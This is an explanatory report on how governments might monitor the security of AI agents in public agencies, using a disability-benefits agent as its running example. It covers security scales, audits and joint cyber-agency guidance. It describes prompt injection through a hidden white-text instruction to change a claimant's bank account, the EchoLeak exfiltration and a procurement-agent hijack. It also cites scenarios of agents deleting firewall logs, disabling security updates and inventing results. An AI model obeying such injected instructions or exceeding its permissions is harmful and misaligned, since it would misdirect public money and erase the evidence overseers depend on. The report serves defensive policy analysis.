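# Government monitoring of the security of AI agent infrastructure in public agencies

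## What agent infrastructure is and what a security level measures

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. An agent can open a case file, write a letter, send it and update the record, whereas a chatbot drafts the letter for an official to check and send. This requires an account to log in with, permissions, connections to other software, somewhere to run, and logs of what the agent has done. Agent infrastructure consists of these systems and protocols, which let an agent act and let people control it.

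Examples of agent infrastructure in Alan Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* include spending limits, sandboxes that preview an agent's actions before they take effect, and undo functions. Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects private companies to build most of this infrastructure because customers want agents they can control. But severe security failures remain possible, so Chan suggests that governments could at least monitor security levels, particularly for infrastructure that government agencies use. Monitoring a level requires a scale, which Chan does not propose. Several scales already exist, but most predate agents, and they grade quite different things.

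### A benefits agent and its parts

Suppose a public agency uses an AI agent to handle applications for a disability benefit. A claimant uploads a form and a doctor's letter. The agent reads both, looks up the claimant's earnings in a tax database, emails the claimant about missing papers and enters a proposed award in the payment system. The payment system pays small awards automatically and passes larger ones to a caseworker.

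Seven parts have to work for this to go well. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how most of these parts can fail.

| Part | In the benefits example | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large language model interprets the documents and picks the next step | It follows instructions hidden in a document |
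| Hosting | A cloud service runs the agent and stores its data | Poor separation lets an intruder move on to a neighbouring agent that issues refunds |
| Identity | An account and a secret key log the agent in to other systems | An attacker steals a key that several agents share |
| Permissions | Rules set which records the agent may read or change | The system checks the rules once at start-up and never again |
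| Tools | Connections lead to email, the tax database and the payment system | A compromised outside tool sends instructions back to the model |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes on each case between sessions | A false note carries over into later decisions |
| Logs | A record shows each action the agent took | Actions by an intruder using the agent's account look legitimate |

The failure in the first row is called prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, somebody could upload a doctor's letter with an instruction, in white type on the white margin, to replace the bank account on the claim. A caseworker wouldn't see the instruction, but the model would receive it with the rest of the letter and might act on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that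 causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Neither attack requires a stolen password, so anyone who can submit an application can attempt prompt injection.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires. The benefits agent needs to read one claimant's earnings at a time and propose an award, so it should not be able to search the whole tax database or alter bank details. These limits do little to prevent prompt injection, but they greatly reduce the damage it can do. The white line may still mislead the model into trying to change the bank details, but the payment system will reject the change.

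Agencies find the rule hard to follow. In a hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, and alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a trusted agent misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The scenario shows why a check at launch goes out of date and why a clean-looking log is weak evidence that a system is secure.

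### Four meanings of "security level"

In the US federal government, a system first receives an **impact level**, which describes the harm that its failure would do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, defined the levels in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). This standard, usually known as FIPS 199, applies to federal systems other than national security systems. An agency considers the loss of confidentiality (someone discloses information without authority), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (people cannot access it when they need it). It rates each loss low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life.

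Two steps then turn many ratings into one. A system usually holds several types of information, and under FIPS 199 each of the three ratings for the system is the highest that any of those types received, the "high water mark". The single overall grade comes from a companion standard, FIPS 200, which NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) explains. One high rating makes a high-impact system. A system is low-impact only if all three ratings are low, and anything in between is moderate. With low < moderate < high, the rule is:

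overall impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

For the benefits agent, the agency can begin with the provisional ratings in NIST's *Special Publication 800-60 Volume II*. It rates unemployment compensation low for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and retirement and disability information moderate for all three. NIST adds that corrupted disability data can reduce people's benefits and in extreme cases threaten life, which can justify a high rating for integrity. If the agency accepts this argument, it could rate integrity high, keep confidentiality at moderate because the files hold medical details, and lower availability to low because caseworkers can process claims by hand while the agent is down. The one high rating would make the agent a high-impact system, so the agency would have to start from NIST's most demanding set of security controls.

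An impact level rates the harm a security failure could cause, so a high-impact system may be well or badly defended. In FIPS 199, NIST recognised that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings, but left them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information in a system gives an adequate worst case. This omission matters more for agents than it did for the databases of 2004, because an agent can store very little data and still hold a key to the payment system. An agency that rated only the data kept with the agent would understate what someone who hijacked the agent could do.

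A **maturity level** grades how fully an organisation has adopted a set of security practices. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the central cyber agency for civilian departments, publishes a maturity model for "zero trust", the practice of checking every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. A separate US model grades agencies' logging in a similar way. These grades apply to organisations and their practices, so a department could earn a good one while a single team runs the benefits agent on a shared key that nobody has reviewed.

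**Class of attacker.** The research organisation RAND (2024) graded security by the strongest opponent that a system can probably hold off. Its subject was the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could manage each, and defined five security levels:

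- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

RAND included maturity in this scale's requirements. SL1 requires at least the Traditional level of CISA's zero-trust model, SL2 the Initial level, SL3 the Advanced and SL4 the Optimal, each along with many other measures. RAND offered its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

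The levels are now common terms in AI security, but they do not fit a benefits office well. An agency that rents a model does not normally hold the weights. RAND also excluded the misuse of legitimate interfaces, and prompt injection except where it makes a computer run code. Even if a developer protected its weights to SL5, the doctored letter would still reach the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five-level scheme to developers' know-how, with 44 attack routes, but it also deals with the theft of secrets rather than the hijacking of an agent at work.

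**Measured attack rate.** Testers can also attack the agent and count how often they succeed. If they submit 200 doctored letters and six of them get a bank account changed, the rate is 3 per cent. This is the only one of these measures for which testers observe the agent under attack, but the figure holds only for the attacks they tried. It also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. If each letter has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, someone who sends fifty succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. RAND gave the same caution about its own estimates, which were the odds for a single operation.

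### Monitoring, audit and certification

Monitoring is the repeated or continuous collection of evidence about a system's security while it is in use. It uses telemetry, the records that a system sends out about its own activity. In the benefits office, telemetry could show on Tuesday morning that the agent had changed forty bank accounts overnight. An audit is a periodic examination against stated criteria by someone independent of those who run the system. Months later, an auditor might compare the agent's permissions with the agency's policy and ask who approved the differences. Certification is a formal finding that a product or service meets stated requirements, and several buyers can rely on the same finding. If the cloud service is certified, the next agency doesn't have to repeat the assessment, but the certificate cannot cover the permissions that each agency gives its own agent.

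Older US documents use "certification" differently. In 2006, NIST used it to mean a thorough assessment of the controls in one system. A senior official relied on that assessment for "accreditation", the decision to let the system operate and accept the remaining risk.

Responsibility for these tasks falls to different bodies. The agency that runs the agent holds the logs and can cut off its access within minutes, but it is judging its own work. A central cyber agency such as CISA is better placed to notice that the same doctored letter has turned up in five departments, if they send it their data. NIST, a standards body, writes criteria for others to apply, and certifiers assess suppliers against such criteria. External auditors report to someone outside the executive. In the United States, the main external auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress.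 For a review of generative AI, GAO selected 12 agencies and examined the lists of AI uses that 11 of them had submitted. It left out the twelfth, the Department of Defense, because it is exempt from some of the reporting rules.

All of them depend on knowing which agents exist. Nick Marinos, a managing director at GAO, said in GovCIO Media's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks* that many agencies still lack a comprehensive picture of their AI. Officials had told GAO for a 2024 report that they were not confident in the totals they submitted, partly because suppliers were adding AI to existing software automatically. Willie Hicks of Dynatrace also argued in the article that lists updated once or twice a year cannot keep up, and that agencies should monitor their agents in near real time. Dynatrace sells monitoring software and would benefit if agencies did this,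 but Marinos, who works for an auditor, describes the same gap.

### How far agencies use agents

The official US figures count AI of every kind, from text summaries to predictive models, and the published totals do not separate out agents, so they give only an upper limit on the use of agents in the agencies that report. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026), the inventory that the White House budget office published in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses in 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100, and attributes part of it to clearer reporting rules. FedScoop notes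 that the count leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, and that agencies had already retired roughly 9 per cent of the listed uses.

Some of these uses are similar to the benefits example. Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, 52 per cent of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. Across government, agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision or action. (This label is separate from the FIPS 199 impact level.) More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risk. The missing information does not show that the systems are insecure, but an overseer who starts from the inventory will often have little evidence to work with. Contractors were involved in 72 per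 cent of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave details, so suppliers may hold much of the evidence about security.

The figures on agents specifically come from industry. Nextgov/FCW's *From Experimentation to Execution* (2026) presents a survey of 200 federal technology managers on agentic AI, conducted in June 2026 by the research firm Market Connections and sponsored by the software company Workday. Workday's *Making Shallow Adoption Deeper Through Trust* reports that three in five respondents said people review some or most of the agentic workflows and outputs in their organisations. Federal offices are evidently using agents, but a share of respondents can't be used to work out how many agents there are or what they may read, change or pay out. The official inventory may not fill that gap soon, because the budget office now lets agencies report common tasks that rely on off-the-shelf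 software in a consolidated category, to limit the reporting burden. An agent added as a new feature of such software could be included in that category without its own entry.

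## The argument for government monitoring and its critics

Chan's piece, which GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists among the centre's work for that year, is mainly a case for leaving agent infrastructure to private companies. Chan adds, as a precaution, that governments should monitor its security. Other researchers have since proposed different overseers, including private auditors and the agencies' own staff, and their evidence bears on several of Chan's premises.

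### From private incentives to public monitoring

Chan begins with companies' incentives. One is that customers want control. Another is that websites want to admit useful agents and keep out malicious ones, which gives them a reason to build ways of telling the two apart. Incentives are weaker for risks that spread across many organisations, because few customers choose a product for its effect on everybody else. For example, if several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, one prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack the agent at all of them.

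Companies may build infrastructure willingly and still leave it insecure. Security is often expensive and may bring no immediate return, and users may not look for it or may prefer a product that is easier to use. Chan accepts that companies could therefore underinvest in security, but gives several reasons they might not. Demand for security rises after high-profile failures. Some protections become easier to provide, as encryption did when processors improved, and private companies championed the encrypted web standard HTTPS. Google's and Microsoft's reputations depend heavily on security, and standards bodies and non-profits press for it. Overall, Chan expects companies to include security features and to improve them after incidents. The advice to monitor security, especially where government agencies are the users, is based on the severe failures that could still happen.

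Chan then suggests monitoring tasks for four types of agency. The last column applies each task to the benefits agent described earlier.

| Type of agency | Suggested task | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Test new agents and infrastructure for user control, neutrality between agents and interoperability | Check that the supplier's spending limits and undo functions work |
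| Cybersecurity | Help organisations find vulnerabilities in their use of agents | Find the key that several agents share |
| Statistics or economics | Gather information on adoption in each sector | Count the benefits offices that use agents |
| Critical infrastructure | Gather information on agents in critical infrastructure | Ask whether a national payment system relies on one |

None of these tasks would produce a security level for a government's own agents. The cybersecurity task comes closest but is a form of assistance, and the tests for consumer agencies do not cover security.

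If evidence emerges that private infrastructure is failing, Chan would consider going further by convening companies to develop standards, regulating them, or setting up trusted institutions to provide the infrastructure. Convening might be worthwhile anyway, but Chan sees no present case for significant intervention. Chan leaves the question of what evidence would justify more to future research. A cyber agency might therefore find that 3 per cent of doctored letters get a bank account changed, but have no basis in the scheme for judging whether that is a market failure or an ordinary defect.

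### How far companies correct themselves

The premise that companies will build the infrastructure is well supported. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems, published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), asking developers, users and researchers how to secure agents. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies from model developers, identity companies, cloud platforms, and makers of monitoring tools and sandboxes. They judged that no layer of the infrastructure was concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the framework.

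*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) gives agent infrastructure three functions: attributing actions to particular agents and people, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. Security monitoring depends heavily on attribution and detection. Yet according to Wallsten and Lam, respondents including the software company Splunk and the non-profit Partnership on AI described standards for logging and observing agents as underdeveloped.

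*Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute (Mahmood, 2026), also lends some support to the worry about underinvestment. It reports that leading AI developers apply security controls to their own internal agents inconsistently, even though these agents write most new code at many of the largest developers. Mahmood blames cost and competition, because a company that pays for strong controls when its rivals do not has less to spend on capabilities than they do. The brief supports Chan's more hopeful point as well, since many organisations give the lack of good security standards as a reason to delay or abandon agents, which suggests that some customers want security before a disaster occurs.

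Customers can reward security only if they can recognise it. A browser shows whether a connection uses HTTPS, but a benefits office has no comparable way to see how well a supplier separates one customer's agent from another's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this leads to adverse selection, in which careful developers bear higher costs than careless ones who make the same claims.

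A strong reputation doesn't guarantee a safe product either. In mid-2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Mahmood recounts that an ordinary-looking business email could cause Copilot to send a user's private data to an attacker, and that antivirus software and firewalls did not stop it. Chan allows for such failures but treats security mainly as a matter of incentives, and prompt injection is also an unsolved technical problem. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a reply to NIST's request, cites the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, because language models do not clearly separate instructions from data. Other replies cited attacks that adapted to the defences and got past them more than 90 per cent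 of the time. A supplier could therefore spend generously on security and still sell an agent that sometimes follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Even in a perfectly working market, buyers would need to know how often this happens.

Relying on correction after failures also means that people are harmed first. Chan's own examples of public oversight followed crises. After the 1987 crash, US regulators standardised the "circuit breakers" that halt share trading, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council was created after the 2008 crisis. Brundage and colleagues add that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In a benefits office, the people harmed would be claimants, who did not choose the supplier.

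### Whether public agencies are different customers

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a government department using agents carries risks similar to a company's, and further ones because it exercises public power. Unlike a bank's customers, people who claim benefits cannot go elsewhere if the office mismanages its agents.

Public agencies are also unusually exposed to prompt injection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, notes that federal agencies process enormous volumes of public submissions and contractors' documents, any of which could carry a hidden trigger. A benefits office, unlike a company, cannot refuse to deal with people it doesn't know. The foundation also expects Russia, China and Iran to adapt techniques they already use against conventional AI.

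However, agencies may be more careful than private enterprises. Mahmood describes them as more risk-averse and quotes CAISI as saying that security concerns "hinder adoption today" within government. But Mahmood also notes that some agencies lack the technical capacity to build their own security for agents. Even a cautious agency in that position must either do without agents or trust the supplier's security claims. The brief does not compare the measured security of agents in the two sectors, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

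Whoever runs a system that holds other people's medical records and pays out public money has a duty to check it, whether or not suppliers generally underinvest. The case for a government monitoring its own agents therefore depends little on Chan's premises about the market. Those premises matter for infrastructure in private use, where a government needs a reason to monitor it at all. Doubts about underinvestment thus weaken the case for monitoring the whole industry much more than the case for starting with government agencies.

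### Monitoring without the power to compel

NIST (2026) said the replies to its request would inform voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Lam argue that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. A court may treat a published NIST standard as the benchmark of reasonable care, insurers may write it into their criteria, and government buyers may put it in contracts. They offer this forecast partly as a warning, because a company whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. If they are right, a monitoring body with no powers of its own could still change behaviour by publishing findings that courts, insurers and buyers act on.

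A government monitoring body would first have to obtain the evidence. Chan's scheme covers when a government might start ordering changes, but not whether suppliers must hand over logs or test results before then. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of leading AI systems have only the access that ordinary users have, and depend on the companies' goodwill for more. Under a voluntary scheme, the suppliers with the most to hide could decline to take part.

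A government can largely solve both problems for its own systems through contracts. It can require logs and tests as a condition of sale and decline to renew if a supplier does not fix faults. But this works only with companies that want the government's business. Brundage and colleagues note that some frontier developers do not sell to government, and Mahmood says that not all of them still supply the Pentagon.

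### Whether the state has the skill

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), writes in its annual report that expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, are "normally uncomfortably scarce". GovAI trains people for such posts, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage, but Brundage and colleagues also report that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise.

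Small specialist teams have nevertheless done demanding work. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. According to Mahmood, CAISI has also shown that an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it run code on a user's machine, copy whole cloud file stores, and send personalised phishing emails to all the user's contacts. But it is uncertain whether a few such teams can cover an entire government's agents, because each agent has its own permissions and connections.

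Agencies could address the shortage of technical staff by sharing experts. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposes a national testing service at CAISI, with the Department of Energy's laboratories as partners, for agencies that cannot test agents themselves. The foundation also proposes paying outside researchers for the flaws they find and reconstituting government technology offices such as the US Digital Service. Chan mentions weak technical capacity as a reason for governments not to build agent infrastructure themselves. Monitoring requires less expertise than building, but it still requires people who can recognize a suspicious log.

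### Surveillance and the central store

Monitoring also creates risks. Chan warns that oversight mechanisms "could enable surveillance or leak data about an agent's activities to attackers". Chan does not elaborate, but both are easy to imagine. Mahmood recommends tamper-resistant logs of every tool call, data access, outside message and file change, along with transcripts of the model's reasoning. In the benefits office, these records would contain claimants' diagnoses and earnings. Officials could use them to examine a claimant's life in far more detail than the claim required, or to watch the caseworkers.

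If a central agency gathered such logs from every department, an intruder who gained access to them could learn the government's weak points, including which permissions each agent holds, which tests it failed, and which faults remain unrepaired. NIST evidently saw some of this danger, since it asked in its request about legal and privacy obstacles to monitoring and about which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities.

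Brundage and colleagues call this problem the transparency–security trade-off, a term from arms control. The information that would reassure an outsider is often the information that most needs protecting. Their suggestions include vetting auditors, dividing sensitive material among several of them, and using data diodes, devices that let a small, agreed amount of information out and nothing back in. Chan describes a shared system that pools anonymised data on agents' behaviour to address risks that spread between companies. A government could adapt it by leaving full logs with each department and sending only counts and alerts to the centre. This would greatly reduce what an intruder could steal, but it would also give defenders less information. Pooled data might show that the same doctored letter had reached five departments without showing which five, so the central agency would need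 a way to ask which ones were affected.

### Private auditors under public rules

Brundage and colleagues would give most of the work to private auditors. Under their definition of frontier AI auditing, outside experts with secure access to a leading developer's confidential information rigorously check what it claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices by the relevant standards. They argue that private firms can pay higher salaries and adapt faster than governments, and that a private system keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. Because they do not trust the market to run this system alone, they would have public authorities set minimum rules for auditors' competence and independence. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke the accreditation of those who did poor work. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which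 supervises the firms that audit US companies' accounts.

The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels. Unlike the security levels described earlier, these grade how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

- AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system, with limited inside information.
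- AAL-2 takes months and adds internal records, deeper technical access and staff interviews.
- AAL-3 is a multi-year engagement with full access to the models and the authority to examine any area of concern.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification designed to detect deliberate deception.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An audit's conclusions at any level can become misleading within days or weeks, because enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter changes the risk. Auditors should therefore state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change.

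Financial auditing also shows how audits can fail. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals despite having auditors, and Brundage and colleagues attribute such failures partly to auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. They urge work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of the group also have a stake in the proposal, since several work at METR, which has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

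The plan has a large gap as a way to monitor public agencies, because it covers the companies that develop frontier models and explicitly excludes organisations that only deploy them. An auditor could examine the model inside the benefits agent and never learn that the agency had given it access to the whole tax database. The paper accepts that high-risk settings need separate checks on deployment, but argues that no audit of a deployer is fully credible unless someone has also audited the underlying model. A government could use both kinds of audit, and the paper recommends that it start by making audits a condition of purchase in fields such as health and defence. The paper's argument about concentrated power is stronger when the government is the user, though the paper doesn't make this point, because a government auditor may then be examining its own employer.

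### Oversight inside each public organisation

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) examined oversight from the perspective of the deploying organisation. They reviewed the literature, interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal), and coded the interviews for recurring themes. They recruited all six officials through a certificate course on public-sector AI that Schmitz coordinated.

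The officials described oversight that would suit agents poorly. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility held real power, including vetoes, but they became involved only when something such as a new project, kind of data or feature triggered a review. After approving a system, organisations generally did not treat oversight as continuing. Relations were often adversarial, and some project teams cut back their plans before showing them to the reviewers. Staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, so they found extra oversight duties a burden. Interviewees who had tried putting reviewers and project staff on the same steering team said it worked better.

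Well-established oversight also generally existed only where the law required it, and only one interviewee knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority over AI. If this is typical, it is a reason not to rely on voluntary monitoring inside government. Guidance may influence suppliers through courts and insurers, but these put much less pressure on a department with no legal duty to act.

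The paper concludes that agents make familiar problems worse, because an agent produces far more events than a review unit can discuss with a project team and works across departmental boundaries. It proposes coordinating oversight centrally but spreading it through the organisation, so that the staff whose work the agent supports also supervise it. Tools would let technical teams and subject specialists do separate parts of the job, present information in terms caseworkers use, and fall back on human checks where an old system leaves no usable record. In the benefits office, a caseworker would judge whether an award looked right while a technical team looked for misuse of the account.

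Schmitz and colleagues call their evidence strong, but it comes from interviews with only six people from one course. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to other countries and that they did not study the role of private suppliers. The interviews were also about existing oversight of digital projects, not agents, so the claims about agents are an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

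*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that auditors based inside an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. It proposes adding external government auditors and a central review function, perhaps in the White House budget office, that would concentrate on the AI systems with the greatest impact. It does not expect the courts to provide this check, because they can confirm that an agency produced its documents but not that the documents are accurate.

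### Proposals to the US government in 2026

According to Wallsten and Lam, the most common position in the replies to NIST was that the government should extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of building new ones. Trade associations wanted the resulting frameworks to be voluntary. Three think tanks proposed more specific arrangements that year, two of them in replies to NIST.

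The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that most agent failures happen because someone gave an agent authority it should never have had. It says designers should therefore start with the outcomes they cannot accept and remove the ways an agent could cause them. For the benefits agent, one such outcome is a payment to a stranger, and least privilege already blocks the most direct way for that to happen. The foundation wants NIST to update its engineering and testing standards for agents, and it wants compliance to be a condition of federal purchases. Testers would examine each agent before it is first authorised and again after significant changes to the model or its configuration. Suppliers would have to provide an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and their origins. CISA would run a centre for sharing incident reports, and a White House task force would alert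 agencies to new risks.

Testing after each significant change may miss an agent whose permissions grow a little at a time, the weakness that Schmitz and colleagues found in Germany. The incident centre would help only after something had gone wrong.

Mahmood's brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, aims most of its mandatory measures at AI developers. Congress could set minimum security standards for all large developers, and the Pentagon could require its contractors to protect models against tampering. The National Security Agency and CISA could attack developers' systems in exercises, with the developers' consent. Organisations that use agents would mostly get voluntary guidance from CAISI, perhaps with free monitoring tools for agencies that cannot build their own. Mahmood favours combining human checks with automated ones, in which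 a small, trusted model monitors a more capable agent and flags suspicious actions. People who have to approve every step tend to start deferring to the agent. The plan would improve the models that agencies buy, but it relies on voluntary guidance to fix the permissions that agencies grant to AI agents.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) pays more attention to agents at work. An agent can hold valid credentials and legitimate permissions and still depart from its purpose, so the foundation wants CAISI to treat oversight during operation as a technical layer of its own. It also proposes a "risk budget" to limit an agent's cumulative exposure over a long task. This addresses the problem of the attacker who sends fifty doctored letters, since each letter may look like a small risk when the system judges it alone. (The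 foundation's other main proposal, a system of credentials for access to powerful hacking capabilities, concerns who may use AI more than how agencies monitor it.)

The foundation would also have CAISI standardise reports of incidents and near misses, including blocked attacks. Near misses would give an overseer evidence before anyone lost money, and a report of a blocked injection need not include the claimant's whole file. But the government would first have to define an incident. Wallsten and Lam note that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the current federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the benefits agent used its own valid account to pay the wrong person, the payment might not count as an incident under those definitions, and the agency might not have to report it.

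## Joint guidance from national cyber agencies on watching agents

National cyber agencies have responded to these problems mainly with advice. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which contains the procurement scenario described earlier (CISA, 2026). In October, three US agencies published practices for incidents in which a highly capable agent goes beyond its instructions. Both documents are advisory, so they give nobody the power to inspect a department's agents or demand its logs. In the United States, CISA's access to agencies' logs depends on separate, binding rules. The two documents do describe in some detail what a person monitoring an agent would need to see and why it is hard to see.

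### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five kinds. Privilege risks arise when an agent can do more than its task requires, like an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Design and configuration risks come from poor decisions at set-up, such as connecting an outside component without reviewing its access. Behaviour risks cover actions that nobody intended, as when an agent told to maximise a server's uptime turns off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to find out afterwards why something happened.

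The structural risks are the least familiar. In the agencies' example, several agents plan and carry out work together, and a small flaw makes them hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. In the confusion, one agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. Checking each component separately might reveal nothing seriously wrong. The agencies therefore recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts.

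In another scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply one and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority over those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them and the evidence they contain.

Designers and operators can use the five kinds as a checklist. The agencies do not grade them, so a department that worked through the whole list would learn more about its weaknesses but still could not state a security level.

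### Low-risk tasks only

The six agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The benefits agent clearly fails this test, since it reads medical letters and can trigger payments without a caseworker. The agencies also advise organisations to consider simpler options before using an agent, including dropping a low-value process.

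The agencies don't define "low-risk". The closest they come is recommending that organizations classify each of an agent's actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. A US overseer could use the FIPS 199 impact level as a rough substitute and question any agent that works in a moderate-impact or high-impact system. The overseer could check this quickly from the public agency's existing paperwork, but would miss an agent in a low-impact system that holds a key to the payment system.

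It is also unclear how long the restriction should last. The introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, but the conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks, and the section on deployment describes giving agents more access and independence as evaluations justify it. The agencies also recommend requiring several agents and a human to agree to high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions, and they observe that agents already support critical work in defence and infrastructure. The guidance most likely means that organisations should start with low-risk work and go further only when they have evidence, which has to come from monitoring and testing.

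### Agents as part of ordinary cyber security

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline. They argue that an agent is software running on ordinary machines and networks, so the frameworks that protect other systems should protect it too. An appendix to their guidance lists what an organisation should have before it introduces any agent, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, and incident response plans that staff regularly test.

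On this view, a department's existing security team would monitor its agents with support from the national cyber agency, and the government would not need a new AI inspectorate. This would help with attacks that involve both an agent and the systems around it. For example, a doctored letter submitted through a web form could mislead the model into sending a fraudulent instruction to the payment system. A team responsible for the form, the model and the payment system can trace the whole attack, while a specialist AI unit might see only the model's part in it.

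However, the agencies concede that existing methods have gaps. Rules written for human staff do not always work for agents, and the relevant standards are immature. Two widely used threat catalogues, from the non-profits OWASP and MITRE, focus on weaknesses in language models and may omit attacks specific to agents. Detection software usually learns what normal activity looks like, so it may miss an intruder who uses an agent's own account. Even a competent security team could therefore learn little about a department's agents unless it also received new kinds of records.

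Someone must also be responsible for acting on those records. The agencies want each organisation's policies to name who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, likewise stressed the importance of strong guardrails through governance in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

### The procurement attack, record by record

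The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping many kinds of records. The table matches these records to the steps of the procurement attack, which the agencies do not do, and adds who would need to see each record.

| Step | Record that could expose it | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation grants broad access and reviews it only at launch | A registry of agents and their authorised roles, with a history of permission changes | The team that manages access, and auditors |
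| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent | Logs of messages between agents, and of each delegation and its expiry date | The owners of those agents |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool | A registry of approved tools and versions, and a log of each tool call and its result | The security team, the tool's supplier and the central cyber agency |
| The agent changes contracts and approves payments | Human approvals, compared with changes in the contract and finance systems | Contract managers and finance officers |
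| The agent's logs look legitimate | Separate logs that the agent cannot alter | Investigators and external auditors |

The history of permission changes is useful mainly before the attack. The attacker inherits access that the agent already has, so monitoring for suspicious permission changes would not detect the attack. The warning sign is an agent that can reach finance systems, email and contracts and has not been reviewed since launch. The agencies also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that it does not list. This would catch an impostor but miss this attack, because the procurement agent is listed.

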